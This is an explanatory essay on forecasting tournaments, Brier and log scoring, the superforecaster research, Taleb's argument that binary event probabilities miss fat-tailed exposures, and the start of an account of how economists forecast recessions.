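# Binary prediction accuracy versus judgment about tail risks and turning points

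## How forecasting tournaments came to measure judgment, 1984 to 2015

In a forecasting tournament, people (and lately AI systems) assign probabilities to future events and receive a score once the outcomes are known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began running small tournaments in 1984 to find out how well political experts predict events. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community funded five university teams to compete in much larger ones. The "superforecasters", people whose probabilities were closer to the outcomes than other people's, emerged from these larger tournaments, as did the claim that judgment about the future is a measurable skill.

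Almost all of this measurement rests on questions about whether a stated event will happen by a stated date. Several critics argue that a good record on such questions is a poor guide to how someone will fare when something rare and enormous happens. The best known of them is Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes on risk. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the tournaments scored and which events they asked about.

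### Questions and scores

A binary question is a forecasting question that resolves yes or no by a stated date, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. The wording has to pass what Tetlock (2015), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, calls the clairvoyance test, which requires that a person who could see the future perfectly be able to answer without asking what the question meant. Many interesting questions fail this test. At the class where Tetlock explained it, the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that people keep asking him in what year computers will reach human-level intelligence. He refuses to answer because he considers the question ill-formed, and Tetlock agreed that it fails.

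The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25.

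Much of the tournament literature uses an older form of the Brier score, which adds the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no". On a binary question, this is exactly double the squared error on "yes" alone, so scores run from 0 to 2. The two forms are easy to confuse. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) write out the two-part formula for a 60 percent forecast that comes true, but give the result as 0.16, the one-part score, instead of 0.32.

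The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its best possible value is zero, and all other values are negative.

| Forecast and outcome | Brier (0 to 1) | Brier (0 to 2) | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, event happens | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.22 |
| 80%, event does not happen | 0.64 | 1.28 | −1.61 |
| 1%, event happens | 0.980 | 1.960 | −4.61 |
| 0.1%, event happens | 0.998 | 1.996 | −6.91 |

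The measures diverge in the bottom two rows. A forecaster who said 0.1 percent was ten times further off in odds than one who said 1 percent, but their Brier scores are nearly the same. Under the log score, the penalty keeps growing as the forecast approaches zero, and it is infinite for a forecast of zero on something that happens. Tetlock calls that "reputational death" and notes that a forecaster can eventually recover from such an error under the Brier score.

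Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and states q, her expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². The derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p), which is zero only when q equals p, and stating a higher or lower probability makes her expected score worse.

A good Brier score has two ingredients. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: events given 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time. Resolution, or discrimination, is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that do not. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the standard decomposition, here for the 0-to-1 scale:

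Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Here N is the number of forecasts, nₖ is the number of times the forecaster stated the probability fₖ, ōₖ is the fraction of those events that happened, and ō is the fraction of all events that happened. The first term is calibration error, the second is resolution, and the third depends only on the questions.

Suppose Anna and Ben forecast 100 events, of which 40 happen. Anna knows only the base rate, meaning how often events of this kind have happened in the past, so she says 40 percent every time. Her calibration is perfect, but her resolution is zero, and she scores 0.24. Ben can tell the more likely events from the less likely ones. He says 70 percent for 50 of them, of which 35 happen, and 10 percent for the other 50, of which 5 happen. His calibration is also perfect, but his resolution is 0.09, which lowers his score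 to 0.15.

A tail event is an outcome far from the usual range, with a low probability and often a large effect. A turning point is a time when a series, such as economic output, changes direction or growth rate. A threshold probability is the probability that a quantity, such as deaths or losses, exceeds a stated level. It is the usual way to turn a question about size into a yes-or-no question.

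### The expert study

Tetlock published the results of his first two decades of work in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. His subjects were 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, among them journalists, economists and intelligence analysts, according to the press account in *the dismal performance* (2010). For each question, they typically rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. Collins gives two examples in *Expert Political judgment*: whether a government would retain, lose or strengthen its position at the next election, and whether GDP growth would be below 1.75 percent, above 3.25 percent, or in between. Most questions resolved within one, three or five years. A handful on national borders and nuclear powers, which Tetlock posed in 1988 and 1997, became fully resolvable only in 2022, according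 to *Long range subjective probability*.

The press account counts 82,361 forecasts, while *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives about 29,000. The larger figure probably counts each of the three ratings separately. If so, the forecasters answered about 27,000 questions, which is close to the smaller figure.

The experts in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* often struggled to beat simple statistical rules or even chance, according to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015). Reviewers liked this finding so much that they tended to overstate it. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, draws the fairer lesson that the experts did badly but others, such as undergraduates, did worse. The "foxes", who drew on many small ideas, had better records than the "hedgehogs", who explained everything by one big idea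 and were more overconfident.

About 15 percent of the events to which experts gave little or no chance happened anyway, according to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner. Yet a summary by the investment-research firm CXO Advisory reports that experts also overestimated the probability of change from the status quo and overpredicted rare events more than well-informed amateurs did. These findings can both be true if the experts expected a lot of change but were poor at predicting which changes would happen. In that case, their problem was discrimination, and telling them to be bolder or more cautious would not have fixed it.

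Tetlock admits that his study had a weakness, because nobody in it was trying to win. He had promised the experts anonymity to get them to take part, and there were no public winners or losers. The study measured how professionals forecast when little depends on the result, which leaves open how well people can forecast when they try.

### The intelligence community's tournament

The US intelligence agencies had their own reason to want forecasts scored. In 2002 they wrongly judged with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and policymakers treated this as certain. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, point out that the recorded assessments never mentioned a base rate. Roughly 26 of 194 countries, or 13 percent, held nuclear, chemical or biological weapons at the time. That figure could not have settled the matter, since there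 was real evidence about Iraq in particular, and Tetlock thinks a sensible estimate before the war might have been 75 or 80 percent. Even at 80 percent, policymakers deciding whether to invade would have faced a one in five chance that Iraq had no such weapons.

In 2011 the National Academy of Sciences issued a report whose main themes included keeping systematic score of analysts' forecasts. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, set up a tournament in which five university teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. It ran for four seasons of about nine months each, until 2015. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) report in *Superforecasting* that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions.

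Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, both at the University of Pennsylvania, led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited forecasters through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. In the early seasons, 83 percent were men, 76 percent were US citizens, and the average age was 36. The project paid forecasters $150 for the first season and $250 for the second regardless of accuracy, and the more accurate ones earned a place on the leaderboard.

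Each season brought between 100 and 150 questions that intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date or whether anyone would enact a no-fly zone over Syria. In the first two seasons, questions stayed open for 102 days on average, with a range of 2 to 418 days. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and could revise their forecasts at any time. A forecast of 25 percent was scored again each day until the forecaster changed it or the question resolved, and the final score was the average over all those days. This rewarded people who reached the right answer early and people who kept reading the news. The researchers compared each score with the average score on the same question, so that nobody could climb the ranking by picking easy questions.

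The project also ran experiments on its volunteers. Chang and colleagues found that a training module of under an hour improved Brier scores by 10 to 12 percent in the first two seasons and by 6 or 7 percent in the last two. The module taught people to start from comparison classes, look for historical trends and extrapolate them carefully. From the third season it also included a heading on "wildcards, accidents, and black swans". When trained forecasters in the last season ticked the principles they had used in a forecast, those who ticked comparison classes were clearly more accurate, but ticking wildcards made no detectable difference. These are self-reports, and wildcards had little chance to affect the answers to the questions, but the results give a fair picture of which habits the contest rewarded.

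The project's best algorithm, which pooled many people's forecasts, had a Brier score 60 percent lower than the plain average of an untrained control group and 40 percent lower than the other university teams, according to Tetlock and colleagues. No individual forecaster achieved these reductions. After the second season, Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports, IARPA stopped funding the other teams. Much of the algorithm's gain came from extremizing. If many people with different information each say 75 percent, the best estimate is probably higher, because none of them has seen all the evidence. The algorithm took the geometric average of the odds and raised it to a power that the researchers had estimated from past results. With a power of 2, for example, odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, and 75 percent becomes 90 percent.

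### The superforecasters

At the end of each season, the project named the top 2 percent of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. The first group had 60 members, the five best from each of twelve experimental conditions, split into five teams of twelve. No one could have been an expert on everything the tournament covered, and *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes the superforecasters as generalists, with backgrounds ranging from pharmacy to venture capital.

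Their second-season scores, on questions that stayed open for at least a month, looked like this on the 0-to-2 scale:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained, in ordinary teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

A forecast of 50 percent on a binary question scores 0.50 on this scale, and the untrained forecasters did only slightly better than that in the first week. The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as the untrained group was in the last week before the deadline. That large an advantage is hard to attribute to chance.

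Part of the superforecasters' lead came from effort. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. They were also better calibrated, but in their 2014 paper Mellers and colleagues attribute much of the lead to resolution, the ability to distinguish events that would happen from those that would not. They also found that calibration across all forecasters was worst at the very top of the probability scale. Forecasters who declared something 100 percent certain were right only about 70 percent of the time early in a question's life, and about 90 percent of the time in its final fifth. The researchers attribute this to a failure to update.

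*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the first 60 superforecasters stayed accurate two years running. If luck had put them on top, their scores should have slid back toward the average in the next season. Individual rank was less steady than the group's average. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, about 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, with some regression to the mean. Luck alone would have kept roughly 2 percent there, so the 70 percent rate is strong evidence of skill.

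The superforecasters' later results are weaker evidence about how much of their skill they brought with them. The project gave them a flattering title and eleven excellent colleagues just as it began to test whether their performance would last. A clean test would have left half of the top performers in their original conditions. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the debate over "How super are supers?" remained open. They planned experiments to find out how well the superforecasters would have done without the label, and how well ordinary forecasters would have done if someone had called them "late bloomers".

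The project became famous for its comparison with professionals. Superforecasters did roughly 30 percent better than US intelligence analysts on the same questions, according to a 2016 study by Goldstein and others, cited by Mellers and colleagues. *False Dichotomy Alert*, a reply to Taleb by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, reports that over four years and more than 400 questions, the project's average scores were between 25 and 70 percent lower (lower is better) than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information. The paper also gives the clearest account of how IARPA picked its questions.

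### Questions between 10 and 90 percent

IARPA wanted questions in a "Goldilocks zone of difficulty", because questions that are too hard or too easy give all forecasters much the same score. Hardly anyone can beat a coin flip at predicting whether the S&P 500 will rise or fall tomorrow, and everyone correctly predicts that a nuclear war will not kill more than 100 million people tomorrow. IARPA therefore used questions about outcomes that its question writers judged in advance to be between 10 and 90 percent likely. It also wanted answers soon, because forecasters learn from feedback and the programme ran for only four years.

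Both choices make sense for a contest meant to find and train better forecasters. A few hundred questions of this kind are enough to show who discriminates well and to check calibration in the middle of the scale. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 30 percent chance, about 30 should happen, give or take five or so by chance. If 45 happen, the forecaster is clearly miscalibrated. The superforecasters' record on both discrimination and calibration is about as solid as anything in the study of human judgment.

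The range applied to questions when they opened. As a deadline approached with no sign of the event, forecasts drifted toward zero, so the data contain many very low probabilities, but most of them reflect how little time was left. Giving an event a 1 percent chance because only three days remain and there is no sign of it is a different task from putting the yearly chance of a great-power war at 1 percent rather than 3 percent. Tetlock and colleagues grant that no one had tested whether their selection and training methods produce people who can cope with tail risks, and they say that this was never the goal.

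The contest also did not sample long horizons. In 1992 a hedgehog in Tetlock's earlier study of experts forecast a war between Russia and Ukraine by 1997, centred on Crimea and the eastern provinces, with oil and gas used as weapons. He got a terrible score, but much of what he forecast happened seventeen years after his deadline. Tetlock says he cannot dismiss the case, and he is right to worry about it, though a forecast that may be seventeen years early is of limited use for planning. The expert study did find that people who beat their peers on short-range questions also beat them on longer ones, though "longer" mostly meant up to five years.

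Several questions concerned a kind of turning point, the fall of governments. But a tournament score is an average that gives every question equal weight, whether the old pattern held or broke. A forecaster who always bets on continuity can therefore score well as long as breaks are few.

One question from the first season shows several of these limits. It opened on 1 September 2011, and the issue was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters followed textbook practice, starting near 20 percent, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowering their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman, caught fishing illegally in South Korean waters, stabbed a coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. The trained teams averaged a score of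 1.44, about what a steady forecast of 15 percent would have earned and worse than the 1.31 averaged by untrained people working alone. For a forecaster who answered all 85 questions that closed and counted toward the first season's scores, the miss added less than 0.02 to the average. That seems about right as a measure of skill, because the same method gives better scores on most questions of this type. But the question's threshold was one death, so every forecaster would have received the same score if the clash had grown into a war, which is where Taleb's objection begins.

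## The case that event probabilities do not measure exposure, 2013 to 2020

Halfway through IARPA's tournament, Taleb and Tetlock wrote *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), about what such contests leave out. The paper separates "binaries", which are yes-or-no predictions and bets, from "vanilla" exposures, whose payoff varies with the size of the outcome. An exposure is what a person or a society gains or loses at each possible size of the outcome. The term "vanilla" comes from options trading, where vanilla options have open-ended payoffs and some "exotic" ones pay a fixed sum.

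An extract from the paper, in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, uses the First World War as an example. A few observers in the early twentieth century saw that Europe's great powers might go to war, but virtually nobody foresaw that the war would kill twenty million people. The score on a question about whether war would break out, like the score on the tournament question about a clash in the China seas, would not have depended on how many people died.

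In *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, a working paper that shares some text with the 2013 one, Taleb grants that people can get good at binary questions, at least over short periods and with rapid feedback. The worry is that people who practise on binary questions will come to treat them as a substitute for the harder question, and so overlook a catastrophic exposure. Neither paper tests this psychological claim.

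Tetlock and colleagues later described the 2013 paper as a failed attempt to bring the two research programmes together. Taleb developed the argument alone and published a formal version in 2020.

### A trader who expects a rise and bets on a fall

*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020) opens with a trader from one of Taleb's earlier books. The trader's manager asks whether the market will go up or down, and the trader confidently answers "up". The manager then looks at the firm's positions and gets angry, because the trader has bet on a fall.

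It is consistent to think the market will probably rise and still bet that it will fall. Suppose the market has a 95 percent chance of rising by 1 percent and a 5 percent chance of falling by 30 percent. The expected change is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55 percent, so a bet on a fall makes money on average, even though it loses 19 times out of 20. The manager asked which direction was more likely, but the firm's profit also depends on the size of the move.

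According to the same paper, Morgan Stanley lost about $10 billion on a crisis it had predicted. In 2007 the bank took a position to protect itself against a "collapse" in real estate. The position made money in a mild decline and lost money in a severe one. A simplified version uses put options, which pay the amount by which a price falls below an agreed level. Suppose the price is 100 and the bank buys one put with a level of 90 and sells two with a level of 70. A fall to 70, 50 or 30 would count as a collapse, but leaving aside what the options cost, the bank gains 20 at 70, breaks even at 50 and loses 20 at 30.

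More of a good thing can also be bad. The working paper gives the example of a ski resort owner in Lebanon who prayed for snow and got so much that avalanches closed the resort.

### From the threshold probability to the expected loss

The stories show that the probability of an event and the expected payoff can differ. Taleb's theorem is about how far they differ when the event is a loss above some threshold.

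Let X be the size of the loss, K the threshold, and p the threshold probability, P(X > K). Someone who thinks only about the event might put the expected loss at K × p, as if every loss beyond the threshold were exactly K. The correct figure counts each loss above K at its full size, weighted by its probability density f(x):

Expected loss above K = ∫ x f(x) dx, from K to ∞

Dividing this by K × p gives a correction factor, the average loss beyond the threshold in multiples of K. If K is $1 million and losses above it average $3 million, the factor is 3.

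The factor depends on the tail of the distribution. In a thin tail, extreme values are so rare that they hardly affect the total, whereas in a fat tail they account for much of it. Taleb illustrated the difference with human height in an interview with Walker. A hormonal disorder might conceivably produce a person five metres tall, but nothing will produce one 500 kilometres tall. He said nobody can rule out the equivalent in finance.

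The standard model of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest possible loss, the probability that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)ᵃ, where a is the tail index. The lower the index, the fatter the tail. With an index of 3, losses above ten times a given size are 1,000 times rarer than losses above that size. With an index of 1.16, they are only about 14 times rarer. The density is a mᵃ x⁻ᵃ⁻¹, so for any index above 1:

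Expected loss above K = [a/(a − 1)] × mᵃ K¹⁻ᵃ = [a/(a − 1)] × K × p

The average loss beyond a threshold K is a/(a − 1) times K, however high K is. Taleb therefore argues that under fat tails there is no typical "collapse" or "disaster" for a binary question to refer to. If the tail index a is 1 or lower, the expected loss is infinite.

In a thin tail, the factor falls toward 1 as the threshold K rises. For a Gaussian (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the integral equals the height of the curve at K. At K = 2.33, which has a 1 percent chance of being exceeded, the height is about 0.0267 and K × p is 0.0233, so the factor is about 1.15. It falls to 1.09 at the 0.1 percent level and 1.06 at the 0.01 percent level, because nearly every value that passes a very high threshold lands just beyond it.

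The table applies these factors to a loss that has a 1 percent chance of exceeding $1 million.

| Tail | Factor | Average loss beyond $1 million | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.15 | $1.15 million | $11,500 |
| Pareto, index 3 | 1.5 | $1.5 million | $15,000 |
| Pareto, index 1.16 | 7.25 | $7.25 million | $72,500 |
| Pareto, index 1.1 | 11 | $11 million | $110,000 |

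A forecast of 1 percent would be equally right in all four rows. An index of 1.16 corresponds to the "80/20" pattern, in which 20 percent of the people own 80 percent of the land.

The theorem is correct and follows in a few lines from classical results about extremes, but how much it matters depends heavily on the tail index. With an index of 3, the binary shortcut is off by a factor of 1.5, which could be acceptable for many decisions. With an index of 1.1, it is useless as an estimate of the loss. Taleb's book *The Technical Incerto Collection* (2020) applies the term "fat tails" to all Pareto-like tails and to other extremely thick ones, so knowing that a quantity has a fat tail is not enough to tell how large the error will be.

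Value at risk, a measure that banks already used, has this defect. At the 1 percent level, it is the loss that a portfolio has a 1 percent chance of exceeding. All four rows of the table have the same value at risk, $1 million. Taleb adds that financial regulators misjudged the loss beyond the threshold because they based the amount that lenders would recover on the collateral's ordinary expected value rather than its value after a default. After the foreclosures of 2007, he writes, most collateral was worth about a third of its expected value. He also suggests that the regulators' error may have caused the 2008 crisis, but the 2020 paper supports that claim only by citing one of his own articles.

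### Rare events that become rarer and worse

In the table, the threshold probability stays the same while the expected loss rises. Taleb also gives an example in which the two move in opposite directions, using the lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm, sigma, measures how uncertain the quantity is.

If sigma rises while a project's expected value stays at $100, the upper tail stretches, so the typical result has to fall to keep the average at $100. On the logarithmic scale, the mean lies sigma/2 standard deviations above the middle of the distribution. The chance of exceeding the mean is therefore Φ(−sigma/2), where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Results above the mean contribute $100 × Φ(sigma/2) of the expected value.

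| Sigma | Median result | Chance of exceeding $100 | Part of the $100 that comes from results above $100 | Average result when it exceeds $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $88 | 40% | $60 | $149 |
| 2 | $14 | 16% | $84 | $530 |

A forecaster who correctly lowers the probability of "success" from 40 to 16 percent has reported only that the project became less likely to pay off. But an investor whose profit begins above $100 should be willing to pay more for the riskier project. Taleb compares this to venture capital, where the riskiest projects seldom succeed but pay the most when they do. He adds that the expected value can rise without limit while the probability of success goes to zero. That is possible in other cases but not in this example, where the expected profit above the mean cannot exceed the mean.

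The lognormal also complicates the division into thin and fat tails, because its factor tends to 1, like a Gaussian's, but very slowly. With sigma at 2, the factor is still about 2.6 at the threshold exceeded 1 percent of the time, and 1.9 at the threshold exceeded one time in ten thousand. The theorem describes the limit as the threshold goes to infinity, but decisions involve finite thresholds.

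The working paper makes a similar point with a mixture of two bell curves, one narrow and one wide, that together have the same variance as a single bell curve. With variances of 0.2 and 1.8, the chance of a move larger than one standard deviation falls from 32 to 24 percent, while the chance of a move larger than three standard deviations rises from 0.27 to 1.27 percent. Someone who counted only how often moves exceeded one standard deviation would conclude that things had become calmer.

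### One correct forecast, two results

Taleb's clearest example is a bet on calm markets. In February 2018, a jump in volatility wiped out XIV, an exchange-traded note that profited when volatility was low. Taleb imagines a fund that earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of that day's price move in standard deviations. The fund predicts that the average daily move over seven days will be below 1 standard deviation.

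In the first version of the week, the moves are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. In the second, six days have no move and one has a move of 5. The average move is 5/7, or about 0.71, in both versions, so the prediction is correct each time. In the first week the fund earns nothing on the five days with a move of 1 and earns 1 on each of the other two, for a total of +2. In the second it earns 1 on each of the six days without a move and loses 24 on the other day, for a total of −18.

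But the fund predicted the wrong quantity. It loses the square of each move, so it makes a profit only if the average squared move is below 1. That average was 0.71 in the first week and 3.57 in the second, so a binary question about whether it would be below 1 would have had different answers for the two weeks. The answers would have shown whether the fund made or lost money but not how much, since a loss of 18 and a loss of 1,800 would have produced the same answer.

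The Brier score has the same limit because the stated probability and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1. The squared difference between them cannot exceed 1, whether the event killed one person or ten million. In a record of 400 questions, no single answer can change the average by more than 1/400. Taleb proves that the score therefore has finite moments (mean, variance and so on), whatever the distribution of the underlying variable. If the forecasts are independent, the distribution of the average score also approaches a bell curve as the number of questions grows.

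A single extreme outcome can dominate the sum of an open-ended exposure, but not a count of binary events. In the working paper, Taleb contrasts the two using the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so fat that it has no mean. A draw from a Cauchy distribution centred on zero is as likely to be positive as negative, and the frequency of positive draws soon approaches one half, as it does for heads in coin flips. For 1,000 flips, he calculates that the chance of getting 50 percent more heads than expected is less than one in 10¹⁸. The average of the Cauchy draws, however, is as erratic after a million draws as after one.

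A forecaster can also continue after any mistake, whereas a bankrupt trader cannot make the next trade, so Taleb would rather judge people by their cumulative profit and loss up to the point of ruin. He also suggested that the M5, a forecasting competition then in preparation, should ask entrants to predict the highest and lowest values of each series.

Taleb's own mathematics shows a drawback of these alternatives. Binary scores converge quickly because they are bounded, which is why the tournaments could identify skilled forecasters from a few hundred questions. Taleb acknowledges that a profit-and-loss record under fat tails needs a far larger sample. Profit measures the right thing, but a career may be too short to measure it reliably, because traders who sell insurance against crashes can look brilliant for years while those who buy it look foolish.

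### What questions at many thresholds recover

The theorem can also be read in the forecasters' favour. The expected loss above K is a/(a − 1) times K times p, where a is the tail index and p is the probability of exceeding K. If the forecaster knows that the tail is Pareto and knows its index, p is the only unknown, and a 20 percent error in p produces a 20 percent error in the expected loss. The same holds for any tail whose shape beyond K is fully known, so the gap between probability and exposure comes from not knowing the shape.

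An example from the working paper shows how large an error that ignorance can cause. With a smallest loss of 1 and a tail index (a) of 1.2275, the chance of a loss above 24.2 is 2 percent. Lowering the index to 1.01 doubles that chance to 4 percent but multiplies the expected loss above the threshold by about 37. The doubled probability accounts for a factor of 2, and the rise in a/(a − 1) from 5.4 to 101 accounts for the remaining factor of nearly 19. If the probability had doubled because all losses grew in the same proportion, with the index unchanged, the expected loss would only have doubled.

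Uncertainty about the index raises the expected loss. Suppose the index a is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.9. The factor a/(a − 1) is 3 at the midpoint, 1.5, but the average of its two possible values, 11 and 2.1, is about 6.6. Taleb proves in general that errors in the index do not cancel out, because the factor curves upward. Someone who uses a single best guess for the index will therefore underestimate the expected loss.

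Could tournaments get at the shape by asking about more than one threshold? The working paper states as a proposition that it is impossible to build a vanilla payoff out of binaries. Yet its own definition of a vanilla payoff adds up binaries over a continuous range of thresholds. The impossibility concerns finite collections of questions, and a footnote in the 2020 paper puts it more carefully: an open-ended payoff would need an infinite series of bets. The underlying identity is

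Expected loss above K = K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, from K to ∞

Each further dollar of possible loss raises the expected loss by $1 times the probability that the loss reaches that level. Suppose forecasters give a 10 percent chance of a loss above $1 million, 5 percent above $2 million and 3 percent above $3 million. The first million of a loss above $1 million contributes 10 percent of $1 million, or $100,000. The second million contributes between $50,000 and $100,000, because the chance of reaching each further dollar falls from 10 to 5 percent. The third contributes between $30,000 and $50,000. Losses above $1 million, capped at $3 million, therefore add between $180,000 and $250,000 to the expected loss. Questions at thresholds in between would narrow the range.

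The answers don't show how far losses might exceed $3 million. If the rest of the tail is Pareto with an index of 3, it adds $45,000 to the expected loss. If the index is 1.1, it adds $900,000, several times the part of the expected loss that the questions covered. When the tail is very fat, raising the highest threshold shrinks the uncovered part only slowly. Under the 80/20 pattern, the excess above 100 times the smallest loss accounts for 41 percent of the expected loss, although only about one loss in 200 exceeds that level. The excess above a million times the smallest loss still accounts for 9 percent.

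Answers at two thresholds do imply a tail index, if one assumes the Pareto shape, but small errors in those answers matter a great deal. Under the same 80/20 pattern, the true chances of exceeding 10 and 100 times the smallest loss are 6.9 and 0.48 percent. A forecaster who gets the first right but says 0.6 percent for the second implies an index of about 1.06, and a factor of 17 instead of 7. That mistake would worsen her expected Brier score on the second question by about 0.0000015, too little for any tournament to detect. IARPA's questions were chosen to be between 10 and 90 percent likely when they opened, so most did not go that far into the tail.

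Real losses usually have a ceiling, which reduces the uncertainty about losses above the highest threshold but doesn't remove it. A war, for example, cannot kill more people than are alive. If the chance of a war with more than 100 million deaths is 0.1 percent and the world has 8 billion people, deaths beyond the first 100 million add somewhere between nothing and 7.9 million to the expected toll. Taleb treats quantities with a very high ceiling as if they had none, which makes little difference when the range is this wide. But many exposures have a much lower ceiling. An insurer whose contract pays at most $3 million doesn't need forecasts about losses above that amount, so a good record on questions about whether losses will exceed given thresholds is directly useful to it.

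### Claims that outrun the proof

Much of the 2020 paper responds to the many psychology studies reporting that people overestimate small probabilities. Taleb accepts that the finding replicates when experimenters state the odds and fix the prize. He objects to extending it to floods, wars or market crashes, where people who seem to overestimate the probability may be accounting for the size of the damage. The mathematics shows that such people could be right to worry, but it cannot show that people in the studies were reasoning this way, and the paper reports no experiment that tests whether they were.

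One well-known study compares people's estimates of how often various causes kill. An unsigned blog post, *It's not every day that you're called an idiot by Nassim Taleb*, objects that death by tornado and death by stroke are the same outcome, so the event already determines the payoff. The objection seems right for one person's risk of dying. Taleb himself lists a patient's survival as a case where the payoff is binary, along with an election result (though not its economic effects) and whether a given customer buys a given product. The objection does not hold for the number of people a tornado season might kill.

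He also writes that war casualties, damage from natural disasters and practically all economic variables have fat tails or come close. The paper supports this with citations but gives no estimates of its own. A reader would need estimates to know how badly a binary forecast misleads in each case, because the factor for an index of 3 is so far from the factor for 1.1.

The conclusion advises people who manage risks never to "operate in probability space". Changing the exposure is often better than refining the forecast. A firm that buys insurance against its largest losses no longer needs to know how large they might be. But to decide whether the insurance is worth the price, it has to weigh the possible losses by their probabilities. The expected payoffs in Taleb's own theorem are integrals over a probability distribution.

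The paper's boldest claim is that a binary forecasting record "is likely to be a reverse indicator" under some distributions or deeper uncertainty. If that were true, people with better scores would tend to make worse decisions about open-ended risks. Taleb proves that a probability and an expected payoff can move in opposite directions when the distribution changes, as they do in the lognormal example. This result about distributions does not show that good forecasters choose bad exposures. If the trader who bets on a fall gave a rise its true probability of 95 percent, he would earn a good expected Brier score, about 0.05, and his bet would make money on average.

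An inverse relationship is easier to imagine where people compete on how often they are right. A fund manager rewarded for winning months has a reason to take bets that usually win a little and occasionally lose everything. Proper scores weaken that incentive, because they reward honest probabilities and leave forecasters free to place their money elsewhere. Establishing the claim would require a comparison of forecasters' Brier scores with their results on open-ended exposures, which the 2020 paper does not make.

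## How forecasters fared at recessions, the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine, 2001 to 2022

Unlike a yes-or-no forecast, a growth forecast gives a number, so it shows how large a slump economists expected as well as whether they expected one. Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), examined private forecasts from the 1990s in a 2001 paper and concluded that "the record of failure to predict recessions is virtually unblemished".

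### Five recessions out of 153

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) later repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, which covers 29 advanced and 34 emerging economies from 1992 to 2014. Their main data are "consensus" forecasts, which are averages of the private forecasts that the firm Consensus Economics collects. Forecasts for each year begin in January of the previous year and end in December of the forecast year. For the United States in 2009, the average forecast started near 3 percent growth and fell over those 24 months to about −3 percent, close to the actual figure.

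A recession in this study is a calendar year in which output fell. This crude definition leaves out the American recession of 2001, because output grew over that year as a whole, and includes Paraguay in 2002, when output barely fell. It yields 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, a base rate of 12 percent.

| Date of consensus forecast | Recessions forecast (of 153) | False alarms (in 1,153 other years) | Average error in recession years, percentage points |
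|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | −5.85 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | −4.82 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | −2.01 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | −0.41 |

Economists rarely forecast in spring that a country would have a recession the following year, and five of the 13 such forecasts they made came true. They predicted most recessions only after the recession year had begun. In October of that year, they still expected growth in 35 of the countries whose output fell.

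These figures make the economists look somewhat worse than they were. A growth forecast is a single number, and a forecaster can see a serious risk of recession without putting that number below zero. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that output will fall by 3 percent and a 70 percent chance that it will grow by 3 percent. Her average forecast is 1.2 percent growth, which the study counts as a miss if the recession comes. So the 148 misses do not show that economists thought those recessions were unlikely.

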